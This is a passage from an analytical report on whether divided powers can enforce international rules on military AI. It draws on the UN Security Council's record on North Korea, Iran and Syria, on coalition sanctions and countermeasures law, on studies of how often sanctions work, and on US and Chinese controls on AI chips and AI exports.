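| December 2006 | First sanctions on Iran | 15 | 0 | 0 | Adopted |
| September 2013 | Destroy Syria's chemical weapons | 15 | 0 | 0 | Adopted |
| November 2017 | Extend the Syria inquiry by 30 days | 12 | 2 | 1 | Russia vetoed |
| December 2017 | Cut North Korea's oil imports | 15 | 0 | 0 | Adopted |
| May 2022 | Cut them further | 13 | 2 | 0 | China and Russia vetoed |
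| March 2024 | Renew the North Korea panel of experts | 13 | 1 | 1 | Russia vetoed |
| September 2025 | Keep UN sanctions on Iran lifted | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed, so sanctions returned |
| September 2026 | Renew the Iran panel of experts | 11 | 2 | 2 | China and Russia vetoed |

### North Korea

North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions five days later. By the end of 2017 it had passed ten sanctions resolutions, all unanimously, with the support of China, by far North Korea's largest trading partner. The resolutions banned North Korean exports of coal, textiles and seafood, capped the country's imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year, and required other countries to send North Korean workers home within two years.

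North Korea still tested six nuclear weapons in those years and fired more than 120 ballistic missiles, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of governments that now tracks the sanctions.

In the December 2017 resolution, which was unanimous, the Council said it would further restrict oil supplies to North Korea if the country launched another intercontinental missile. Doing so required another vote, and after North Korea launched one in 2022, China and Russia vetoed the restriction. It was the first time any permanent member had vetoed sanctions on North Korea.

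In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that had reported on the North Korea sanctions since 2009. It had wanted an end date for the sanctions themselves in return for renewing the panel, whose mandate ran out on 30 April (Security Council Report, *May 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026). Russia had a fairly obvious motive, since its army was by then firing North Korean missiles at Ukraine. Kenyon's *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (2026), which is highly critical of both governments, points out that the panel's last report had covered Russia's own violations.

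The UN sanctions on North Korea are still in force because they have no end date. Russia can't lift them without a new resolution, which the United States could veto. The panel of experts that monitored the sanctions needed a new mandate every year, so a single veto was enough to close it. Whoever drafts a resolution can therefore influence whether a later veto preserves a measure or ends it, by choosing whether to give the measure an end date.

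In October 2024, eleven governments, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, France and the United Kingdom, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to do the panel's work. The team's first report, which focused on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, found that North Korea had supplied at least 100 ballistic missiles, 9 million shells and rockets and more than 11,000 troops, according to Euromaidan Press' *North Korea’s troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine*. A second report, in October 2025, covered cyber theft and North Koreans who take remote computing jobs under false names.

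The team can probably be blunter than the panel, which included Chinese and Russian experts. But the team's eleven governments are all American allies or close partners, and other states have no duty to answer their questions. North Korea calls the team "illegal" (Daily Maverick, *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says*). Publicity hasn't stopped the thefts. The American government says North Korea stole another $400 million in cryptocurrency in the three months after the second report, bringing the total for 2025 above $2 billion (Global Sanctions, *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report*, 2026).

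### Iran and the snapback

In February 2006, Russia and China voted for the IAEA board to refer Iran to the Council. They then supported all six resolutions that the Council passed on Iran's nuclear programme between 2006 and 2010, but they also weakened them. The first sanctions, for example, exempted the reactor that Russia was building at Bushehr.

In 2015 Iran reached a deal with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. It would enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent, far below weapons grade, keep a small stockpile and accept closer inspection. In return the others would lift most of their nuclear sanctions. The Western governments worried that if Iran cheated later, Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring the UN sanctions back. The negotiators' answer was snapback, which the Council wrote into resolution 2231:

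1. A government that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by Iran.
2. The Council then has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president does.
3. Any permanent member that wants the sanctions back can veto that resolution.
4. If the Council hasn't adopted it when the 30 days end, the old sanctions apply again.

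Under this arrangement, a veto could restore sanctions on a violator rather than block them. One Western government could restore the sanctions by itself, and Russia and China gave up their power to stop it when they voted for the arrangement. The arrangement would last only until 18 October 2025.

The United States left the deal in May 2018, while IAEA inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits, and reimposed its own sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In August 2020 the Trump administration tried to use snapback anyway, arguing that resolution 2231 still named the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed, including France and the United Kingdom, and the president of the Council declined to take the matter further.

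France, Germany and the United Kingdom had a better claim to restore the sanctions on Iran, and gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 8 September South Korea, as Council president, introduced a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it on 19 September. A week later Russia and China proposed extending resolution 2231 by six months, but only the same four countries voted in favour, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

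Russia denied that snapback had restored the UN sanctions on Iran. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", its representative told the Council, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Russia argued that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and had not exhausted its dispute procedure. Russia and China also maintain that the subject left the Council's agenda on 18 October. Britain replied that snapback requires only a notification. Britain's reading of resolution 2231 is fair, though Russia's point about the dispute procedure has some basis in the deal. The UN Secretariat treated the sanctions as restored and put the sanctions list back on its website.

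Snapback could restore the sanctions without the consent of Russia and China, but the committee that administers them works by consensus. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), the committee held no meetings in its first six months, though it let nine requests for exemptions from the asset freeze go through. Russia and China objected to its draft report. The dispute also kept the Council from agreeing on who would chair its committees that year. Secretary-General Guterres proposed members for a new panel of experts, but the Council never approved them.

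Western members could at least keep the subject under discussion, because the veto doesn't apply to votes on the agenda. They won procedural votes by 11 to 2 in March and again in June 2026. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* covers the June meeting, where Liberia suggested that the Secretariat report on the sanctions until the members settled their dispute.

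On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council for the first time in twenty years. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls Council action unlikely because of this opposition. Eight days later Russia and China vetoed an American resolution to extend the panel's mandate by a year. Nobody had ever sat on the panel, so the immediate loss was small, but the veto ended any chance of filling its seats.

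American officials said they would now focus on getting a chair for the committee and updating the sanctions list, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Russia and China can obstruct both steps too. Another option is to copy the team that monitors sanctions on North Korea. Two weeks after the Anadolu report, Massoud (2026) reported in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* that the United States wanted a new multilateral body for Iran.

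Russia has closed down monitoring in Mali as well as in Iran and North Korea. In August 2023 it vetoed the renewal of the sanctions on Mali and of their monitoring panel, which had criticised Malian troops and their foreign security partners. The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, said after the Iran vote that members had also delayed or refused appointments to the panels for Yemen and the Central African Republic (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026).

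### Syria

Of the cases considered here, the removal of Syria's chemical weapons came closest to success. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, Russia proposed an alternative, and by 14 September the two powers had agreed that Syria would give up its chemical weapons. The Council made this binding two weeks later. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the last of roughly 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left the country in June 2014.

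Chemical attacks in Syria continued, often with chlorine, which has too many civilian uses to ban outright. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could determine whether a chemical weapon had been used but had no mandate to identify who had used it. In August 2015 the Council unanimously set up a joint inquiry with the OPCW to identify those responsible. Russia voted in favour even though it had annexed Crimea the year before and was about to send its air force to fight for President Assad.

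In 2016 the inquiry blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for a mustard gas attack. The Council renewed the inquiry that November, again unanimously. But when Western members proposed sanctions based on its findings in February 2017, Russia and China vetoed them. The Council had promised in 2013 to impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria didn't comply, but as with North Korean oil, carrying out the promise required a later vote.

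In April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. An inquiry mandated by the Security Council was due to report on 26 October. On 24 October Russia vetoed an extension of the inquiry's mandate, saying that members ought to read the report first. The report blamed the Syrian government. Russia then vetoed two more extensions, on 16 and 17 November, the second of which would have lasted only 30 days, and the mandate expired.

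Russia complained, correctly, that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun, which they had said was too dangerous. A better inquiry might have persuaded more people, but a Russian-backed draft resolution to redesign it won only four votes, and the Council was left with no inquiry at all.

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention then bypassed the Council. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24, with no state holding a veto, to let the OPCW itself identify attackers. In response to the new OPCW team's findings on Ltamenah, the parties suspended Syria's rights in April 2021 by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. These decisions restored the first two steps of enforcement, detecting a breach and ruling on it. The Council still imposed no penalty, which Wasil attributes to Russia's support for Assad.

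### What the division explains

The order of events doesn't always support blaming the Council's enforcement problems on fragmentation, the division of the major powers into rival groups that no longer back the same rules or penalties.

North Korea built its bomb while the Council was united, so its own determination explains the bomb better than any veto does. Division among the major powers does explain why the Council has added no sanctions since 2017 and why the UN panel closed. It also gave North Korea more to gain from breaking the rules, because Russia became a major buyer of its weapons. North Korea's trade with China reached pre-pandemic levels in 2025, according to Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), but this alone is weak evidence that China has stopped enforcing the sanctions. They were already in place before the pandemic, and North Korea had closed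 its own border in 2020.

In Iran's case, the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal before Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019, when France, the United Kingdom, Russia and China were all trying to save it. China's representative told the General Assembly in October 2026 that the withdrawal and the later American strikes had caused the impasse. This is true of the deal's collapse, but Iran itself chose to start enriching uranium to 60 percent in 2021. The strikes of June 2025 then made inspection much harder. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA calls safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". A government at war also has other reasons to keep inspectors out, so even a fully staffed panel of experts would not have got them in.

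Russia and China's refusal explains why the panel is empty and the committee idle. It probably also explains why the two referrals had different results. After the 2006 referral, the Council issued an order within six months and imposed sanctions within eleven. However, there was no war then, and the members had not spent a year arguing over whether Iran was on the agenda.

Syria is the clearest example. Twelve Council members voted to extend the inquiry into chemical weapons attacks there by a month, but Russia vetoed the extension and the inquiry ended. UN sanctions might not have stopped Assad anyway, since he was fighting to survive and was already under American and European sanctions. In 2013, Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons after the United States threatened a bombing campaign.

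### Whether military AI would be any different

North Korea, Iran and Syria had no veto, and the permanent members had some shared interest in disarming them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only the five permanent members as nuclear powers, so each benefits when no other state acquires nuclear weapons. All five had also renounced chemical weapons. They have made no such commitment on military AI, which all five build and several have used in recent wars. They also sell drones and software to friendly states. The Council may therefore be less ready to act on military AI than its record on these three countries suggests.

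The closest precedent for a permanent member accused of breaking a weapons rule is from 2024, when the American government accused Russia's army of attacking Ukrainian soldiers with chemical weapons. Wasil notes that American sanctions followed and that Russia lost its seat on an OPCW body, but that the OPCW did not officially investigate the alleged violations. The chemical weapons treaty has inspectors and covers a weapon that nearly every government considers abhorrent. An accusation that an army had skipped tests on a targeting aid would be much easier to dismiss.

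The United States, like Russia, protects its partners. It vetoed several resolutions demanding a ceasefire in Gaza, and it would be unlikely to allow sanctions on Israel over targeting software. A state that buys armed drones from China might expect similar help from China.

In the earlier example of the compliance condition, a state gains 10 by breaking a rule, has an even chance of being detected and loses 40 if punished. The threat of punishment deters it only if q, the chance that a detected breach leads to punishment, is above one half. For UN penalties against a permanent member, q is zero, so better inspectors and harsher sanctions add no deterrence. For a permanent member's close partner, q may be nearly as low. A small state without a protector might well face a q above one half, but it is also least likely to have the most advanced systems.

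Permanent members do not always shield their partners from sanctions, however. Russia had a reactor contract with Iran and China bought Iranian oil, yet both voted for sanctions once the text exempted the interests they cared about most. An arms supplier might likewise accept an embargo on untested software if its existing drone contracts were exempt, although the exemption would weaken the penalty.

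### What divided powers still agree on

The Council still functions on many subjects. In October 2022, eight months after Russia invaded Ukraine and five months after the veto on North Korean oil, it unanimously created a new sanctions regime for Haiti, with a panel of experts. It unanimously renewed its sanctions on Congo in 2026.

Permanent members also let resolutions they dislike pass by abstaining. On 11 March 2026, less than two weeks into the war with Iran, the Council adopted resolution 2817, which condemned Iran's attacks on its Arab neighbours and demanded an immediate halt. The resolution had 135 co-sponsors and passed with 13 votes. Russia and China could have vetoed it but abstained. Resolution 2840, on medical care in war, also passed because Russia and the United States abstained.

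These votes suggest that the Council can still act. However, the sanctions on Haiti were aimed at gangs that no permanent member protects, and resolution 2817 demanded a good deal from Iran without imposing new sanctions. Rules on military AI are most likely to pass in the same circumstances. The Council might well agree to punish an armed group that used autonomous drones, or to adopt general language about civilians. But these votes set no precedent for punishing the army of a permanent member's partner.

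### Ways around the veto

Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto. It debated the Iran veto on 1 October 2026, the last day allowed. Governments that cast a veto have to hear other members' complaints, and China used its turn to blame the United States. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said the procedure "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action", according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). Four years of such debates have not visibly made Russia or the United States more reluctant to veto. The debates may have some value in embarrassing a government that cares about its standing with other countries, but they impose no penalty.

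Under the 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution, the General Assembly can act when a veto stops the Council from dealing with a threat to the peace. It can recommend collective measures, including force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Any nine Council members can call an emergency session, and permanent members can't veto the request. In 1951 the Assembly recommended an arms embargo on China, whose troops were fighting UN forces in Korea. In 1956, after Britain and France invaded Egypt and vetoed Council action, it sent peacekeepers there. Both countries withdrew, though American financial pressure on Britain probably contributed more than the Assembly's action. In March 2022, 141 states voted to demand that Russia leave Ukraine, but Russia did not withdraw.

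The General Assembly can only recommend sanctions, so the governments applying them would mostly be those already willing to. It can, however, set up investigations. In December 2016, after repeated vetoes over Syria, it voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to create a body to collect and preserve evidence of serious crimes there. Prosecutors in Europe have since used the body's files. A similar body for military AI could preserve test records and software logs for use by a court or a later government. The 167 votes for the Assembly's 2025 resolution on military AI suggest that a majority might support such a body, although that resolution called for far less.

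A snapback clause agreed in advance comes closest to enforcement. The Council could approve an embargo on a particular state's AI weapons and suspend it for as long as the state cooperated with an agency. If the agency's board then declared a breach, the embargo would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep it suspended. Iran's case suggests several improvements. The clause should specify exactly who can trigger it, which would have avoided the argument of 2020, and whether a dispute procedure must come first. The experts should already be in their posts, with a mandate that doesn't need yearly renewal. The committee should be able to approve its reports by majority vote, because the consensus rule gave Russia and China back much of the power that snapback had taken away.

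Even with better drafting, the permanent members would have to vote for the clause while they still agreed about the state in question, as they did in 2015, and they would never accept one that applied to themselves. The clause also could not make a government enforce sanctions it says do not exist. If China decided that a restored embargo was void, Chinese companies could keep sending software updates, and the Council would need China's consent to penalise them.

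### A vote that would count against the pessimists

Neither another resolution on human judgment in military AI, however large its majority, nor sanctions on a militia would be much evidence that the Council would enforce norms against a major power's partner. A vote by that power to renew an inquiry into its partner would be better evidence, but Russia cast such a vote in 2016, after investigators had blamed the Syrian government for chemical attacks, and still vetoed sanctions three months later.

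If a permanent member let the Council penalize one of its partners for breaking rules on military AI, that would be substantial evidence that the Council can enforce such rules even when its members are divided. For example, an agency might find that a country had let its Chinese drones choose human targets in breach of its commitments, and the Council might then order an embargo on the drones and their software under Chapter VII, with China voting in favor or abstaining. The evidence would be stronger if the Council appointed a panel within a few months, the panel named a Chinese supplier, and China let the Council renew the panel's mandate the following year. An American abstention on similar measures against Israel, or a Russian abstention on measures against Belarus, would be equally strong evidence.

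## Sanctions and supply controls imposed outside the Security Council

Governments can stop doing business with a country without the Council's permission. In the days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and others froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and restricted sales of advanced electronics to Russia. Russia can veto sanctions in the Council, but it could not veto these measures. A group of willing governments is therefore the most likely source of penalties for a major power that breaks norms on military AI.

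### The case for acting without the Council

A group of governments imposing supply controls can start small because the most advanced AI chips depend on a handful of companies. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and ASML in the Netherlands sells the machines that print their finest circuits. The American, Taiwanese and Dutch governments could deny these chips to a violator without waiting for 190 others to agree, and more governments could join later.

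The group doesn't need police or soldiers either. Hathaway and Shapiro's *Outcasting* (2011) argues that law can work by denying rule-breakers the benefits of cooperation, which it calls outcasting. Medieval Iceland had no police, so its courts declared offenders outlaws and forbade everyone else to help them. The two lawyers' summary of their argument, Opinio Juris' *Outcasting* (2011), uses the World Trade Organization (WTO) as its modern example. The WTO can't fine a member that breaks trade rules, but it can authorise the injured member to raise tariffs on the offender's goods.

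Allies could keep the untested targeting aid off their shared network, and its supplier could stop sending software updates. Both penalties would hurt immediately. But outcasting works only on a state that values what the others can withhold, and it works better when somebody with authority decides who has broken the rules. The WTO has lacked that authority for appeals since December 2019, when American refusals to approve new judges left its appeals body unable to function. A member that loses a case can still appeal, but there are no judges to hear it.

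### Penalising states that stay out

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a club whose members cut their carbon emissions and charge a tariff on imports from non-members, penalising countries simply for not joining. In his model, coalitions that don't penalise outsiders are stable only if their members do very little, but small trade penalties can hold together a large coalition that makes deep cuts.

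The same idea would help the strict agency in the earlier membership example. Joining was worth −2.8 to the state, so it stayed out and got 0. If members imposed a penalty of 3 on outsiders, staying out would be worth −3, and the state would join. It would then face an expected penalty of 16 for a breach, more than the 10 it could gain. Penalties on outsiders can therefore make strict rules compatible with wide membership, which penalties on members alone couldn't do.

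Later work supports the idea, at least for carbon. Lashkaripour's *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (2025) compares two policies: a climate club, and border taxes that charge for the carbon in imported goods whether or not the exporting country has joined a club. The border taxes achieve only 3.4 percent of what ideal worldwide carbon pricing would, while the club achieves between 33 and 68 percent. Most of the club's effect comes from the threat of a penalty, because a country can escape the penalty by joining.

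Tariffs are a credible threat partly because they bring in revenue and can make foreign sellers lower their prices, so members may gain by imposing them. Refusing to sell drones or chips brings neither benefit. A military AI club could use general tariffs instead, but its members would have to be willing to risk a trade war over how another country's army tests its software. The United States and China could also retaliate on a scale that few members would tolerate.

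### The law of countermeasures

Some penalties need no legal justification. A government can usually refuse visas, end aid or stop selling chips if it never promised to provide them. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. A government does need a justification when the penalty would break a promise, for example by raising tariffs above the level in a trade treaty. Trade law has an exception for security interests, and the law of countermeasures provides a more general justification.

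A countermeasure is an act that would normally be illegal but that a state may take because another state has wronged it. Dias (2024) explains that the aim must be to make the other state stop or repair the breach, not to punish it. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, the injured state should first call on the offender to comply and offer to negotiate. The response must be proportionate to the injury, be as reversible as possible, involve no threat or use of force, and end when the offender complies.

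States can take countermeasures only against a breach of international law, and a state that ignores the non-binding 2023 Political Declaration hasn't committed one. Other governments could stop selling it chips, but they couldn't break a trade treaty in response. If that state's army used an AI targeting aid to carry out unlawful strikes, the state whose citizens died could take countermeasures over the strikes.

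Lawyers disagree about whether states other than the injured one may also take countermeasures. The Commission's articles recognise the right of "injured" states, but Chatham House, the London research institute, points out that they don't cover whether other states have the same right. The courts haven't settled the question either. In 1986 the International Court of Justice rejected the American claim to have acted against Nicaragua on behalf of Nicaragua's neighbours. Chatham House thinks the Court may have objected only to the circumstances of that case, at least for the American measures that didn't involve force.

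Supporters of a wider right to take countermeasures argue that some duties, including the basic rules of humanitarian law, are owed to every state. They add that if only the victim could respond, a powerful army could bomb a poor country and face countermeasures only from a government with almost nothing to withhold. Opponents worry that strong states would decide for themselves who had broken the law and punish weak states while claiming to act for the common good. Both concerns are reasonable. The dispute has become more urgent since the 2022 freeze of Russia's reserves, which some lawyers defend as a countermeasure by states that Russia hadn't attacked.

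Governments have discussed countermeasures by states other than the victim mostly in connection with cyberattacks. Estonia's president endorsed collective countermeasures in May 2019, and Delerue's *States’ Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace* finds that ten other states have since taken varying positions. Delerue complains that states and scholars often confuse third-party countermeasures with collective ones. An uninjured state acting alone for the common good raises different problems from allies helping a victim that has asked for help. A coalition would face less legal risk if the victim took the lead and the others limited themselves to retorsion (unfriendly but lawful acts).

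### How often sanctions work

Estimates of the success rate run from about 4 percent to about 40 percent, mostly because researchers count different things.

The best-known figure for how often sanctions succeed is 34 percent, from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007). The book studied 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000, and scored 204 results because some cases had two goals or several phases. Each result was marked from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning side got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed, and the two marks were multiplied. A score of 9 or more counted as a success, so a goal partly achieved with modest help from sanctions was enough. Seventy results met that threshold.

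The success rate depended heavily on the goal. Modest demands, such as freeing a political prisoner, succeeded in 22 of 43 cases. Attempts to stop smaller military adventures succeeded in only 4 of 19, none of them after the 1960s. A demand that an army test its software might count as modest in peacetime, but during a war it would look much more like an attempt to interfere with a military adventure.

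Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, had rechecked the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition of the same study. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and nothing else explained the concession better. Only five cases met these criteria. He attributed 18 of the others to force, found no meaningful concession in eight, reclassified six as trade disputes or otherwise not sanctions, and called three indeterminate. Because he didn't recheck the 75 failures, his recount could only lower the success rate.

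The two sides also interpret historical cases differently. Hufbauer and colleagues credit American sanctions with ending the British and French invasion of Egypt in 1956, while Pape credits a Soviet nuclear threat. Many historians give more weight to the American pressure on the pound. Researchers can therefore reclassify such a case as a success or failure of sanctions without any new evidence.

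The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than fifty scholars and officials, studied the 23 UN sanctions regimes on countries between 1991 and 2014, which it divided into 63 episodes (Graduate Institute, Geneva, *Targeted Sanctions*). It judged each episode on three separate measures of success: whether the sanctions coerced the target into changing its behaviour, constrained it by limiting its resources, or signalled that it had broken a norm. *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, by Biersteker and van Bergeijk, gives the resulting rates.

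| Study | Sample | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 204 results from 174 cases, 1914–2000 | Goal at least partly met, with at least modest help from sanctions | 34% |
| Pape | 115 cases, 1914–1990 | Significant concession that nothing else explains better | 4% |
| Consortium, coercing | 63 UN episodes, 1991–2014 | Target changes its behaviour | 10% |
| Consortium, constraining | Same episodes | Target has fewer resources for the banned activity | 27% |
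| Consortium, signalling | Same episodes | Target is marked out as having broken a norm | 27% |

These figures don't measure the chance that a coalition's sanctions would enforce a military AI rule. The Consortium studied only UN sanctions, which bind every state. *UN targeted sanctions datasets (1991–2013)* (Biersteker, Eckert and colleagues, 2018) notes that they also give legitimacy to other governments' measures. United Nations University's *UN Targeted Sanctions* (2017) reports that the UN has never used sanctions alone, so researchers can't easily isolate their effect. Diplomacy accompanied them 97 percent of the time, sanctions by individual states or regional bodies 90 percent, and the threat or use of force 62 percent. CNAS's *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019) puts the consensus success rate of ordinary trade and financial sanctions at about 40 percent, but it counts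 any "meaningful behavioral change" as success.

The conditions under which sanctions succeed are more useful than average success rates. Biersteker and van Bergeijk find that sanctions succeed nearly half the time when trade between the two sides was worth more than a tenth of the target's economy. About 40 percent of successes come in the first year, before the target has found other suppliers. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, sanctions worked in 46 percent of cases where the two sides had been friendly and 19 percent where they had been hostile, and most of the latter also involved military force or threats. Sabatini and Isard (2025) add that sanctions work better when allies coordinate. European sanctions over targeting software are therefore more likely to work against a NATO ally than against Russia.

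### Electronics for Russian weapons

The restrictions on Russia are the largest recent attempt to keep weapons components from a permanent member of the Security Council. The United States, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom published a shared list of 50 customs categories of goods that Russian arms makers need most, including processors, memory chips and parts for navigation systems. Western companies stopped selling these goods directly to Russia, but traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia began buying them and sending them there.

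Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10 percent below their level before the sanctions. Most of the foreign parts they traced in Russian weapons came from companies based in the countries imposing the controls. A chip may pass through three distributors before it reaches a shell company in Hong Kong, so the manufacturer often doesn't know where it went.

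Some of these parts run military AI. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could find and choose targets by itself. The drone's computer was built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small module that factories and hobbyists use in robots. Such a module is much harder to control than data-centre chips because it costs a few hundred dollars and fits in a pocket.

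The controls made Russia pay far more for many of these goods, which were sometimes of poor quality. In December 2023 the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry, and over the following months many Chinese banks delayed or refused Russian payments. Penalising intermediaries seems to have worked better than appealing to them. But Russia found other ways to pay and made more drones each year, so the controls constrained its army somewhat without changing what the army did.

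### American controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. When it announced the restrictions, the American government warned that China could use the chips for military AI, both to improve its army's planning and to build autonomous systems. No rule forbids an army to do either, so the government was not accusing China of breaking one.

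American policy on the less powerful chips has changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay within the American limits. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher) reports that the administration told Nvidia three months later that sales could resume. In December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow sales of the stronger H200, with the American government taking a quarter of the revenue. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But Kessler testified in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite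 approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

An American rule in force since 19 November 2026 covers chips that Chinese companies use without importing them, for example by renting a cluster in Malaysia and training a model there over the internet. A data centre outside China now needs an American licence if it uses controlled chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because somebody there might pass them on. Customers headquartered in the United States are largely exempt.

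Data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off the access. The research firm SemiAnalysis has already counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled because of the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling, that is roughly 750,000 to a million chips.

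China still has much less computing power than the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. The estimate compares only two sites, and a country can spread its chips over many. Epoch AI attributes the gap to a shortage of chips rather than electricity, since Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and its best ones use more energy for the same work. This is consistent with the controls working, although Huawei might have lagged behind Nvidia without them.

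The chip gap constrains China's army less than it does China's AI companies. An army can take priority over civilian customers if chips are scarce, and drones and targeting aids need few chips. The controls probably slow the development of only the most ambitious Chinese military systems.

### China's draft controls on AI

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable and says one of its aims is to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

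The Chinese draft covers companies that install a restricted model abroad, but not foreigners who use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The new American rule on chips, by contrast, was written to cover remote use. A foreign army would usually want its own copy of a model on a secure network, so the Chinese draft could affect it more than ordinary customers. But the draft exempts technology that is already public, and Chinese companies publish some of the best downloadable models, so an army refused a licence for one model could use another.

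China could use these controls to enforce norms on military AI by refusing licences to armies that misuse it. But the draft doesn't refer to any of the international documents on military AI, and a licensing office could just as easily grant licences to friendly governments and refuse them to hostile ones.

### When one supplier refuses

A single company can also restrict the supply of military AI. Anthropic had been supplying its AI model Claude to the US Defense Department, including on classified networks, under terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

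On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally associated with foreign adversaries. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said that its terms also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, but it accepted use for all lawful purposes. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they looked like retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

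A supplier such as Anthropic is well placed to refuse because it knows how often its model makes mistakes and can act without an inspectorate or a vote. But the government had another supplier by the end of the day, and the penalty fell on Anthropic, which had tried to enforce the limit. If OpenAI and Google had also refused the same uses that week, the department would have had to choose between weaker models and stricter terms.

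The department also had a serious argument that an elected government, not a private company, should decide how the armed forces use what they buy. Anthropic had set the limits itself, and no state had accused the United States of breaking an international rule. A company's refusal would look more like enforcement if it applied a published norm that the company's government had endorsed, such as a requirement to test a system before using it in combat.

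### Rival supply chains

All these measures are weaker when the target can buy elsewhere. Russia obtained Western chips through China and also bought Chinese ones. In December 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Each American restriction gives Chinese customers another reason to accept Huawei's shortcomings, and their orders help pay for its next chip. Threatening to withhold chips may therefore be more useful than actually withholding them.

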